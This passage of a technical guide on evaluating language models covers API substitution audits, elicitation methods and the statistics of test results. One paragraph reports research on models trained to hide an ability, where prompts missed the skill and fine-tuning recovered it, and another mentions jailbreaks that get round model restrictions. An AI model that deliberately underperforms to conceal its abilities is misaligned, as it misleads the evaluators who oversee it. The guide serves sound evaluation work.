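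To decide whether 7 is large, the tester can use a permutation test. They pool all the replies, deal them at random into two new sets and calculate D again. Repeating this, say, 1,000 times shows how large D gets when the sets differ only by chance. If only four of the 1,000 shuffles give 7 or more, the p-value is 0.004, so a difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4 percent. Power varied widely. The test always detected when the weights of Llama 3 70B had been rounded to 8 bits, but it detected the same change in Llama 3.1 8B only 8 percent of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. Replacing one model with another was much easier to detect. The test caught every replacement except those within the Llama family, where it caught about three quarters.

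The distance can also miss differences between systems, because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one system writes "red red" half the time and "blue blue" the other half, and another splits its replies evenly between "red blue" and "blue red". They never give the same reply, yet the distance between them is zero.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and flagged 11 of them. They accepted either full precision or the common 16-bit version as genuine, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint failed. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Together.ai passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose that their coauthor Liang co-founded Together.ai, and they say no host learned of the results before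 publication.

A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. On programming exercises, the distance was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. A harmless detail, such as the template that wraps the user's text before the model receives it, can also set off the test. The standard template for Llama 3.1 included the current date, but the token counts showed that the hosts were using an older template without it. Gao and colleagues switched to the older template so that the prompts would match.

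Outsiders don't have a closed model's original weights, so the trusted set has to come from the developer's own API or from the same endpoint at an earlier date. The test can show that a reseller differs from the developer, or that an endpoint has changed since March, but not that the developer was serving the advertised model in March.

### Cheaper and more forgiving tests

Later researchers have tried to reduce the cost of such checks and the number of false alarms. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests a single token and its log-probabilities, which are precise enough to reveal small changes. The researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. The method doesn't work if a provider withholds log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the replies. It looks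 for prompts where the most likely next tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change in the model can then change the output. The researchers tried it on 131 endpoints at about a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives.

Other work deals with hosts that serve the right model in slightly different ways, or that replace it on only some calls. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts for differences that look like a change of temperature, then counts the replies that are still very improbable for the genuine model. It kept false alarms within the intended limit on 26 honest endpoints, and with a few hundred requests it could detect a substitution affecting 10 percent of calls. The tester needs a copy of the genuine model to score the replies.

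*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's identity by asking about obscure facts at the edge of what it knows. A model may repeat the same wrong answer to such a question, and a different model is unlikely to share all of those mistakes. The method caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. In a survey of six platforms, 7 of 28 endpoints did not match the models they advertised. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents once the tester has collected reference answers. *AgentProv* (2026) instead records which tool a model chooses in a given situation, because small changes to the prompt rarely alter that choice.

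In most of these tests, the inventors evaluated their own methods on substitutions they chose. A host that knew which questions an auditor would ask could send only those to the genuine model.

### Making a test repeatable

Before the first call, the tester should choose a dated snapshot and read the provider's change log for its retirement date.

The program that makes the calls should save each complete response, including the returned model name, request identifier, time, status and token counts. A returned name that differs from the requested one is strong evidence of rerouting, but a matching name is weaker evidence that the requested model answered, because whoever runs the endpoint writes that field and a dishonest reseller can put anything in it.

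Running a small fixed set of prompts before, during and after the main test can reveal a change in the model. Twenty prompts with ten replies each are enough for the comparison that Gao and colleagues describe, with the first round as the trusted set. Including items that the model gets right about half the time helps to detect small changes. In the multiplication test, a model that always gets two-digit products right will probably still do so after a small change, but its score on numbers near the longest it can multiply may shift. The results for each kind of item should stay separate, because a fall on one can cancel a rise on another in the combined score.

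Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A tester who runs a weekly check with a 5 percent false-alarm rate can expect two or three false alarms a year from an endpoint that never changed. A 1 percent rate reduces this to about one every two years. Repeating a suspicious check the next day takes little effort.

Every transcript is worth keeping, because the provider will eventually withdraw the model. DeepSeek offered one experimental model, V3.2-Speciale, for two weeks in December 2025 and included the expiry date in its web address. The hosting company Anyscale withdrew its Llama endpoints in August 2024 while Gao and colleagues were still collecting replies from them. Anyone with enough hardware could still run Llama because its weights were public, but when a company retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

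Others can still regrade saved replies, as a forum user did with GPT-4's programming answers, but they can't try a better prompt on a retired model. Any follow-up that needs new replies, such as running the composite numbers missing from the GPT-4 prime test, has to happen before the retirement date. A tester who expects a dispute should therefore publish the prompts and transcripts while critics can still query the model.

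## Giving the model a fair chance to succeed

A tester's first run usually uses the plainest prompt that states the task. If the model does badly, the tester can't yet tell whether it lacks the ability or the prompt, settings or surrounding program got in the way. Elicitation is meant to settle this. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test drew out and what better elicitation would have drawn out.

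*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best, improved models about as much as training them with five to twenty times more computing power. The guide tells testers to establish a baseline, run a small pilot and report the changes that didn't help as well as the ones that did.

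### From a plain instruction to extra training

| Step | What it can repair | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Nothing yet, but it sets the baseline | One call per item |
| Clearer format | Misread instructions, answers in a form the grader rejects | A little of the tester's time |
| Worked examples | Confusion about what the task is | More input tokens on every call |
| More reasoning effort | Slips in tasks with several steps | Often several times as many tokens, and longer waits |
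| Larger token budget | Runs that end before the work does | Up to tens of millions of tokens per task |
| Tools | Missing facts, arithmetic slips | Setting up the tools and guarding against cheating |
| Scaffold | Losing track of a long task, handing in unchecked work | Programming time and many more calls |
| Several attempts | Bad luck on a single attempt | The price of every attempt, plus a way to choose among them |
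| Fine-tuning | Refusals and habits that prompts don't change | Training examples and the provider's fee |

It makes sense to start at the top, where the repairs take little effort, and to use the failed replies to choose the next step. In guidelines based on its own testing, METR (2024) sorts failures by how easily a tester could fix them. "Spurious" failures have a simple fix that works on almost any task. For example, a bug may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, a model that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens. METR calls its advice informed guesses and had not tested whether failures fall into these groups.

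How a tester should respond to a wrong answer in the multiplication test depends on the claim being tested. METR counts bad mental arithmetic as a real failure when the model has no alternative, and as a tradeoff when the model could have used code. The tester can add "use code for all arithmetic" to the prompt if the claim allows a code tool, but not if the model has to answer in one pass.

### How much the wording matters

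Early users of GPT-3 found that a weak prompt could hide the model's abilities. On Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored below chance in the paper that introduced the model. Gwern reports that better prompts raised its score to over 70 percent. GPT-3's arithmetic also improved greatly when numbers were written with commas, because commas change how the software splits numbers into tokens.

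Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3 models on French-to-English translation and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation. The Curie model scored 33.3 with a prompt that contained only the names of the two languages, colons and the French text, and 27.9 with ten worked examples in the format OpenAI had used. They argued that examples mostly show a model which task to do and don't teach it how.

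Their figures suggest that the layout mattered more than the examples. With ten examples in the colon layout, Curie scored 33.4, almost the same as with none. A single example lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated it as part of a continuing story. The result also depended on the model, as the smaller Babbage scored lower with the plain prompt (23.5) than with the ten-example prompt (25.1).

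Worked examples can still hurt a much newer model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 had to decide whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With a standard legal benchmark's prompt, which included worked examples, it got 83 of 154 clauses right (53.9 percent). Without the examples, it got 143 right (92.9 percent). Two Claude models had scored above 87 percent with the original prompt, so comparing the models on that prompt alone would have greatly understated GPT-5.4's ability.

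Changing a prompt's format can change a model's score even when the meaning stays the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting: capital letters in a label, the spaces after it, or whether the options had letters or Roman numerals. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's scores with the best and worst formats were 76 points apart. They also tested GPT-3.5 through its API, using 320 formats on 53 tasks, for an average of under $10 per task. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 6.4 points, and the largest was 56.

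Part of this variation comes from the grading. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions under 12 differently worded prompts. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25 to 90 percent when they took the option with the highest probability as its answer. When a second model judged the full replies instead, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to half a point. Some of the spread that Sclar and colleagues found probably comes from the scoring too, because they compared the options' probabilities or matched the start of the reply, which are methods that Hua and colleagues criticise. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as steady as those from a model judge.

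The average score can stay steady across prompts while results on individual questions change. When people checked a sample of the replies, only 73 percent of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 prompts, and on a set of very hard science questions only 52 percent did. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four open models and found that, on average, 54 percent of the variation in results on individual items came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular item. One prompt was rarely the best for every item, so a tester can't expect to find a single wording that fixes every failure.

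Stronger models seem to be less sensitive to the prompt. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares three prompts on questions from the American law school entrance exam, and the leading models scored about 97 to 99 percent with all three. On the larger of two question sets, with 1,037 questions, changing the prompt moved the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by less than two points. But these models had almost no room to improve, and GPT-5.4's results on the contract clauses show that the prompt can still lower a later model's score by 39 points. A tester should try at least a few different layouts, with and without examples, and read some failed replies before concluding that the model can't do the task.

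For the same reason, when comparing two models, it is fairer to spend the same effort on finding a good prompt for each, even if the prompts end up different. Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suited one model often didn't suit another.

### Reasoning and token budgets

Letting a model reason before it answers can affect its score more than any change of wording. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o got 42 percent of 100 GSM8K problems right when it answered directly and 90 percent when it reasoned first. Reasoning didn't consistently help on three other benchmarks, and even with reasoning, typing errors in the GSM8K problems lowered the score to 70 percent. So it is worth proofreading the items before paying for more reasoning.

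A longer task takes many calls, and the model may run out of its total token allowance. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of raising this limit. They gave six models, all since replaced, far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain |
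|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

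The FrontierMath figure is rough, because it comes from 12 problems and the gain differed greatly between models. Tokens also matter on the two programming benchmarks, where the gains were small because the usual limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on these two rose by about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Extra tokens seemed to help little on HealthBench. AISI suggests that they help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

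AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 percent of the hacking tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so it also lowers estimates of how long a task a model can handle. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that the best recent models succeed 80 percent of the time on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours.

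At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Running 71 tasks five times each would therefore cost about $3,550 for a single model. AISI found that each doubling of the limit added about the same number of points, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before.

The security company Irregular, which ran similar tests alongside AISI, proposes choosing a limit by calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose ten runs at a low limit cost $20 and one succeeds, ten at a medium limit cost $60 and five succeed, and ten at a high limit cost $100 and six succeed. The cost per success is then $20, $12 and about $17. The medium limit suits a company that wants the work done cheaply, but a tester who wants to know the most the model can do needs the high limit, because it produced one more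 success.

### Tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts

A scaffold connects the model to the tools the claim allows. It passes on the model's commands, returns the results and controls when the run ends. METR's minimum is a scaffold that lets the model reason, use a command line and see the output, and continue when a task involves more text than the model can take in at once. McFadyen and colleagues handled such long tasks by replacing older parts of the record with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens.

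A tester comparing scaffolds should change only the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of five models on a benchmark for AI assistants, keeps reasoning off in every run, so a difference in reasoning mode can't be mistaken for a scaffold effect. The scaffolds might still compare differently with reasoning on.

Letting a model submit more than one answer, a simple addition to a scaffold, raised scores on all five of McFadyen and colleagues' main benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. On HLE, the gain was 25.2 points when the scaffold told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the smaller figure overstates what a user would gain, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, and a user who doesn't know the right answer can't pick it out. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on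 most of the benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

The same caution applies to separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. On HLE, the long run succeeded 41.7 percent of the time, and at least one of the ten short runs succeeded 60.6 percent of the time. On FrontierMath the figures were 62.5 and 65.3 percent, but the three newest models did better with the long run.

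To turn several attempts into one answer, the tester needs a way of choosing that doesn't rely on the answer key. For code, the scaffold can run tests that the user would also have. For a number, it can take the most common answer. Suppose a model gets 40 percent of products right and its wrong products never coincide. In five attempts, the right product appears at least twice with probability

1 − 0.6^5 − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6^4 ≈ 0.66

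so choosing the most common answer raises the score from 40 to at least 66 percent, for five times the price. If the model tends to make the same mistake each time, the gain is smaller. Either way, the result describes the model with five attempts and a vote, and the tester should report it that way.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a set of examples. Some providers sell it to customers who have only API access. The customer uploads the examples and gets a private version of the model to call. Testers with access to the weights have more options.

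Fine-tuning can reach abilities that prompts don't. *The Elicitation Game* tested models that researchers had trained to hide an ability, so they knew what there was to recover. Prompts recovered it on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. Ordinary models may not hide abilities in the same way, so these results show that prompts can miss an ability, but not how often they do.

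Fine-tuning can also teach the model something new, which makes the result harder to interpret. A model whose multiplication score rises from 5 to 90 percent after training on 50 examples probably had most of the skill already, but if the same gain took 100,000 examples, the training may have taught it to multiply. The tester should report the number of examples and, if possible, the scores after training on several smaller sets.

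### Keeping the test items out of the search

A tester who tries many prompts and keeps the best will get a good score partly by luck. Suppose 20 prompts would each get 50 percent of items right in the long run. On a test of 50 items, chance moves each score by about 7 points in either direction. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 63 percent. Real prompts tend to succeed on many of the same items, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

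The remedy is to split the items at random into a development set and a held-out set before starting. The tester tries out prompts, settings and scaffolds on the development set, then fixes the configuration and runs it on the held-out set, and only that second score counts. METR treats a much higher development score as a sign that the tester has fitted the prompt to the development items.

The division works only while the held-out items stay out of the search. If the tester uses the held-out failures to improve the prompt, those items become development items, just as Sabeti's question about hard drives stopped being a fair test once he changed his prompt to fix the answer. With generated multiplications, the tester can make another set. A tester with 200 legal questions that took a month to write might use 50 for development and has to be much more careful with the other 150.

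The only repairs METR allows during the final test are for crashes and other spurious faults. If one of these makes a run fail, the tester may fix it and repeat the run, or even count the run as a success. This makes sense for estimating how capable a model might become with more work, since such faults are easy to remove. It would mislead a company that wants to know how often its system will work next month, because its customers will experience the crashes. Repairing only failed runs can raise the score but not lower it, so a careful tester reports the score both with and without the repairs.

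### Telling help from doing the task

A prompt that contains the answer will nearly always work. For example, "Multiply 483,917 by 726,054. Hint: 351,349,873,518" tests only whether the model can copy. Gwern's argument that the important question is whether any prompt works therefore goes too far if taken literally.

A workable rule is to let the model receive only the test item, the results of any tools the claim allows, and a fixed text that the tester wrote without looking at the test items and sends with every item. This follows METR's guidelines, which let a tester supply missing knowledge if a single piece of text could supply it for all tasks. If a model fails because it lacks a hint about one particular task, that counts as a real failure.

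Under this rule, "write the numbers with commas", "check the last digit before you answer" and worked examples that use other numbers all count as help. "The answer begins with 351" does part of the task. So does a person who reads the working and replies "look again at the third row", because they had to find the mistake. Even "wrong, try again" breaks the rule, unless the claim is about the model combined with something that could check its answers in ordinary use. Tests that a programmer runs on code usually meet that condition. Comparing a multiplication with the known product doesn't, because someone who already has the product doesn't need the model.

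When a task has few possible items, a prompt can be the same for every question and still contain all the answers. For example, a prompt for questions about capitals could list the capital of every country. So the general text must not include the answers. It may describe a method such as long multiplication, but the test then shows only whether the model can follow a method it has been given. Whether models can do this was one of the points disputed in the argument over Apple's puzzles.

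Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, offers a way to measure how much a prompt contributed. For a model that doesn't reason first, the value of a hint in bits is

log₂(probability of the answer with the hint / probability without it)

If a model gives the right product once in 1,000 attempts without a hint and once in two with it, the hint is worth log₂(500), or about 9 bits. For a model that reasons, Pass lets the version without the hint compensate by thinking longer. By this measure, the model would typically need about 500 times as many tokens without a 9-bit hint, and a hint it could replace with a little more thinking is worth very little.

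This measures the size of the contribution but not whether it was fair, since adding commas might contribute as many bits as revealing a digit. A high value is a good reason to reread the prompt and check that it doesn't reveal any of the answer.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A tester can always try another prompt. *The Evals Gap* (2024), by the AI safety testing company Apollo Research, states that the field has no principled way to measure how hard a tester tried. It compares the problem to jailbreaking, in which users find prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Developers look for such prompts before releasing a model, yet users have often found one within hours or days of the release.

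Without a rule for when to stop, testers who expect a model to succeed may try more prompts than those who expect it to fail. Under METR's guidelines, the tester removes every spurious failure and then addresses the most important remaining causes of failure on the development items. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, the tester may stop after addressing the top five causes. AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks.

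A flat score can be misleading. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who counted only complete successes would have seen zeros at 1, 5 and 20 million and might have stopped there. On long tasks, it is better to count the steps completed as well. It also helps to check how failed runs ended. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, about a third on TerminalBench used up their tokens, compared with at most 8 percent on the other four benchmarks. Most of the rest ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and more tokens would probably not have helped them much.

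For the multiplication test, the tester could write the following plan before the first call. The claim still concerns immediate answers without tools, with a required rate of 90 percent.

1. Generate 200 pairs for development and 100 held-out pairs from a different seed.
2. Keep reasoning and tools off, and take one reply per item. The wording, the way of writing the numbers and the worked examples may change. The reply may contain only the digits of the product, though the model may write them in reverse order for a program to turn round.
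3. Run the plain instruction on the development pairs. If it gets at least 95 percent right, go straight to step 6.
4. Otherwise, read 20 failed replies, make one change aimed at the most common cause, and run the development pairs again.
5. Stop when three changes in a row have failed to raise the best score by 5 points, or after 12 changes in total.
6. Run the best configuration once on the held-out pairs, and apply the claim's cut-offs of 85 and 95 correct answers.

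Reversing the digits is worth trying because the model can then start with the rightmost digit, where carrying begins. The program that reverses them does no arithmetic, so this counts as help under the rule above. The whole search takes at most 2,600 calls on the development pairs, and most of the calls are very short.

Suppose the model gets 4 percent of products right with the plain instruction. Adding commas raises this to 11 percent, adding worked examples raises it to 19, and reversing the digits raises it to 34. The next three changes don't improve the score. The tester stops after these six changes, and the model gets 31 of the 100 held-out products right. This result counts against the claim, though how far it shows that no prompt would have worked is a separate question.

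If the claim allows reasoning, the plan also needs a rule for setting the token limit. The tester could double the limit until fewer than 1 percent of replies reach it, since a higher limit wouldn't help replies that ended on their own. If the model has a code tool, it may well get every development pair right with the plain instruction, in which case further elicitation can't improve its score on those pairs.

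## How many trials to run and how to compute the result

A model that gets 70 of 100 items right would probably get a slightly different score on another 100 items, and might get a different score on the same 100 if the tester sent them again. Before drawing a conclusion, the tester has to estimate how large these chance differences are.

### More items or more replies per item

Scores vary by chance for two reasons. One set of items may happen to be easier than another, and the model may answer the same item correctly on one call and wrongly on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise.

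Sending every item several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but does nothing about data noise. Adding new items reduces both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide written at Anthropic, puts this in a formula:

variance of the score = (V_items + V_replies / K) / n

Here n is the number of items and K the number of replies per item. V_items measures how much the model's success rate varies from item to item, and V_replies measures how much its replies to a single item vary. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true success rate.

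In one of Miller's examples, the model's success rates on individual items are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, which makes V_items 1/12 and V_replies 1/6. The formula then gives these standard errors:

| Items | Replies per item | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

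If new items are free, as in the multiplication test, using every call on a new item is better than repeating old ones. If a lawyer has to write each item, collecting repeated replies to the same items may be the only affordable way to gain precision. Repeats are also enough when the claim concerns only a fixed list of questions, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with published questions.

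Ten replies to each of ten items are not 100 independent results. Treating them as independent in the example above would give a standard error of 5 points, when the real one was 10.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove prediction noise, because it changes the behavior under test. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three open models on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, ten times under each of 12 configurations. With one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4 percent of the bugs at temperature 1 and 20.4 percent at temperature 0.

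The runs also differed at temperature 0. In two of Qwen3-32B's runs on the same bug, one different word early on led to a broken program in one run and a working fix in the other. Across the 12 configurations, the best and worst of ten runs with the same settings were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

### The margin on a success rate

When the tester sends each item once and marks it right or wrong, the standard error depends only on the success rate p and the number of items n:

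standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a result of 70 percent on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 9 points either way, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 61 to 79 percent. If many testers repeated the procedure with their own items, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

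The formula also shows how much uncertainty repeated runs leave behind. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5 percent, and its ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.15 points for one run on 500 items. Subtracting the variance between runs leaves

√(2.15² − 1.1²) ≈ 1.8 points

which comes from the choice of those 500 bugs. No number of repeats would remove it.

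The usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable on small tests and when scores are near 0 or 100 percent. For a model that gets 20 out of 20, it gives a margin of zero, even though the model could still fail on other items. For 19 out of 20, it gives an interval from 85 to 105 percent.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulating 80,000 tests with 3 to 100 items, where they knew the true success rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formula for large samples.) Even with 100 items, the "95 percent" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval is

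(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent. For 19 out of 20, it runs from 76 to 99 percent. The Bayesian alternative treats every success rate as equally likely before the test and then updates on the results. It also gives 76 to 99 percent here, and free software computes both.

For 70 successes out of 100, the Wilson interval is 60 to 78 percent, almost the same as the usual one. Bowyer and colleagues averaged over true rates from 0 to 100 percent, so much of the shortfall they found at 100 items probably comes from very high and very low rates. They accept that the usual formula, which Miller recommends for tests with many questions, works well with thousands of items. Since the Wilson interval is as easy to compute, a tester may as well use it for any single success rate.

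All these intervals cover only chance. If the grader rejects good answers, adding items produces a narrower interval around the wrong number.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose a model fails 100 times out of 100. Its success rate could still be above zero, and the tester can work out how far above. If the rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

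(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a model fails every trial, its success rate is at most about 3 divided by the number of trials, with 95 percent confidence. That limit is 3 percent after 100 failures and 1 percent after 300. For 99 percent confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3. The same rule applies to errors, so a model that gives 100 correct drug doses in a row could still be wrong up to 3 percent of the time.

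The 3 percent limit means different things depending on how the tester divided the calls among items. If all 100 failures came from a single item, 3 percent is the upper limit on the model's success rate on that item. If they came from 100 random items, tried once each, it is the upper limit on the average success rate over the whole set those items were drawn from, and the model might still solve one item in 50 every time. The rule doesn't apply to nearly identical replies at temperature 0. The limit holds only for the configuration the tester used.

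### One success in k attempts, or k out of k

Programmers often let a model try several times and keep a version that passes their tests. The usual measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Screenshots are weak evidence because they too may show one success from many attempts, but here the tester reports k and counts the failures.

To estimate pass@5, a tester could make exactly five attempts per item, but the result would be noisy. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a 2021 paper that deals with this problem, uses more attempts. If c of n attempts succeed, then

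pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts. There are 15,504 ways to pick five of the 20 and 6,188 ways to pick five of the 17 failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 6,188 / 15,504, or about 0.60.

A simpler method substitutes the observed rate of 15 percent for p in 1 − (1 − p)^5, which gives 0.56. Estimates made this way are too low on average, because overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers the result.

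Pass@k is a good way to show that a model can do a task at all, if someone can check the answers. A model that writes a working program in one attempt out of 20 can write it, and a user with good tests can find the attempt that worked. Pass@k means little if the answers can't be checked or if guessing works. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also points out that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model and doesn't predict or limit performance after training, such as fine-tuning.

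A reliability claim needs the single-attempt success rate, pass@1, or a stricter measure. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). A model that succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.80 but a pass^5 of 4,368 / 15,504, or 0.28. Readers who see only the 80 percent figure may overestimate how often the model succeeds five times in a row.

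*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and a program checked whether the company's records were correct afterward. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7 percent of attempts. It solved 89.4 percent of the tasks at least once but only 10.9 percent in all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of attempts, less than 15 points more than Qwen, but it solved 47.5 percent of the tasks in all 20.

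A tester could not have predicted this from the single-attempt rate alone. If Opus 5 had a 66.5 percent chance on every task, it would solve only 0.03 percent of them 20 times in a row (0.665^20). It must be nearly certain to solve some tasks and much less likely to solve others. Repeated replies also let a tester find out which tasks these are, but the tester has to compute the measures for each task before averaging them.

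### Comparing two models

A tester often wants to know whether one model is better than another. If each model gets its own random items, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. Suppose model A gets 70 percent of 200 items right and model B gets 75 percent of another 200. The standard error of the difference is then 4.5 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be chance.

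Giving both models the same 200 items usually makes the comparison more precise, because neither model can benefit from an easier set. In this invented example, both models get 135 items right and both get 45 wrong. Only A gets 5 right, and only B gets 15 right. The scores are still 70 and 75 percent, but the comparison now depends on the 20 items where the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of those items would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only 4 percent of the time. Using the same items reduces the standard error of the difference from 4.5 to 2.2 points.

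Pairing helps less if the models succeed on different items. If only A had been right on 30 items and only B on 40, each model's total could have been the same, but a split at least that uneven happens by chance more than a quarter of the time.

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that they mostly agree on which questions are hard. Comparing two models on the same items therefore removes much of the data noise, typically leaving more prediction noise than data noise, so averaging several replies per item can improve a paired comparison a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison of single replies needs a gap of about 11 points to rule out chance. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

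Before testing, the tester can calculate how many items a comparison needs. For an unpaired test with one reply per item, the number per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / (p_A − p_B)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Separating 70 from 75 percent takes 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 items per model, while separating 50 from 70 percent takes only about 90. If the models disagreed as rarely as in the paired example above, about 300 shared items would be enough to detect the 5-point difference.

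Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are needed to detect a 3-point difference. Because of an arithmetic slip, the example uses 1/9 instead of 1/12 for the variance of the paired difference. The corrected number is about 730, which is still far more than many specialised tests contain.

A tester who cares only about the items in the test can instead repeat the whole test. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified typically takes 9 runs per model, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Those runs can show which model is better on these 500 bugs, but the other model might do better on a different 500.

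### Related items

The formulas so far assume that items are independent. Ten questions about the same contract are not, because a model that misreads the contract may get them all wrong.

DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for questions being grouped by passage, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

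Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of reusing templates on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of each school word problem with details such as the numbers changed. With 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. The usual confidence intervals stayed about as wide, so they contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

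A textbook formula gives the approximate cost of grouping. If each group has m items, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

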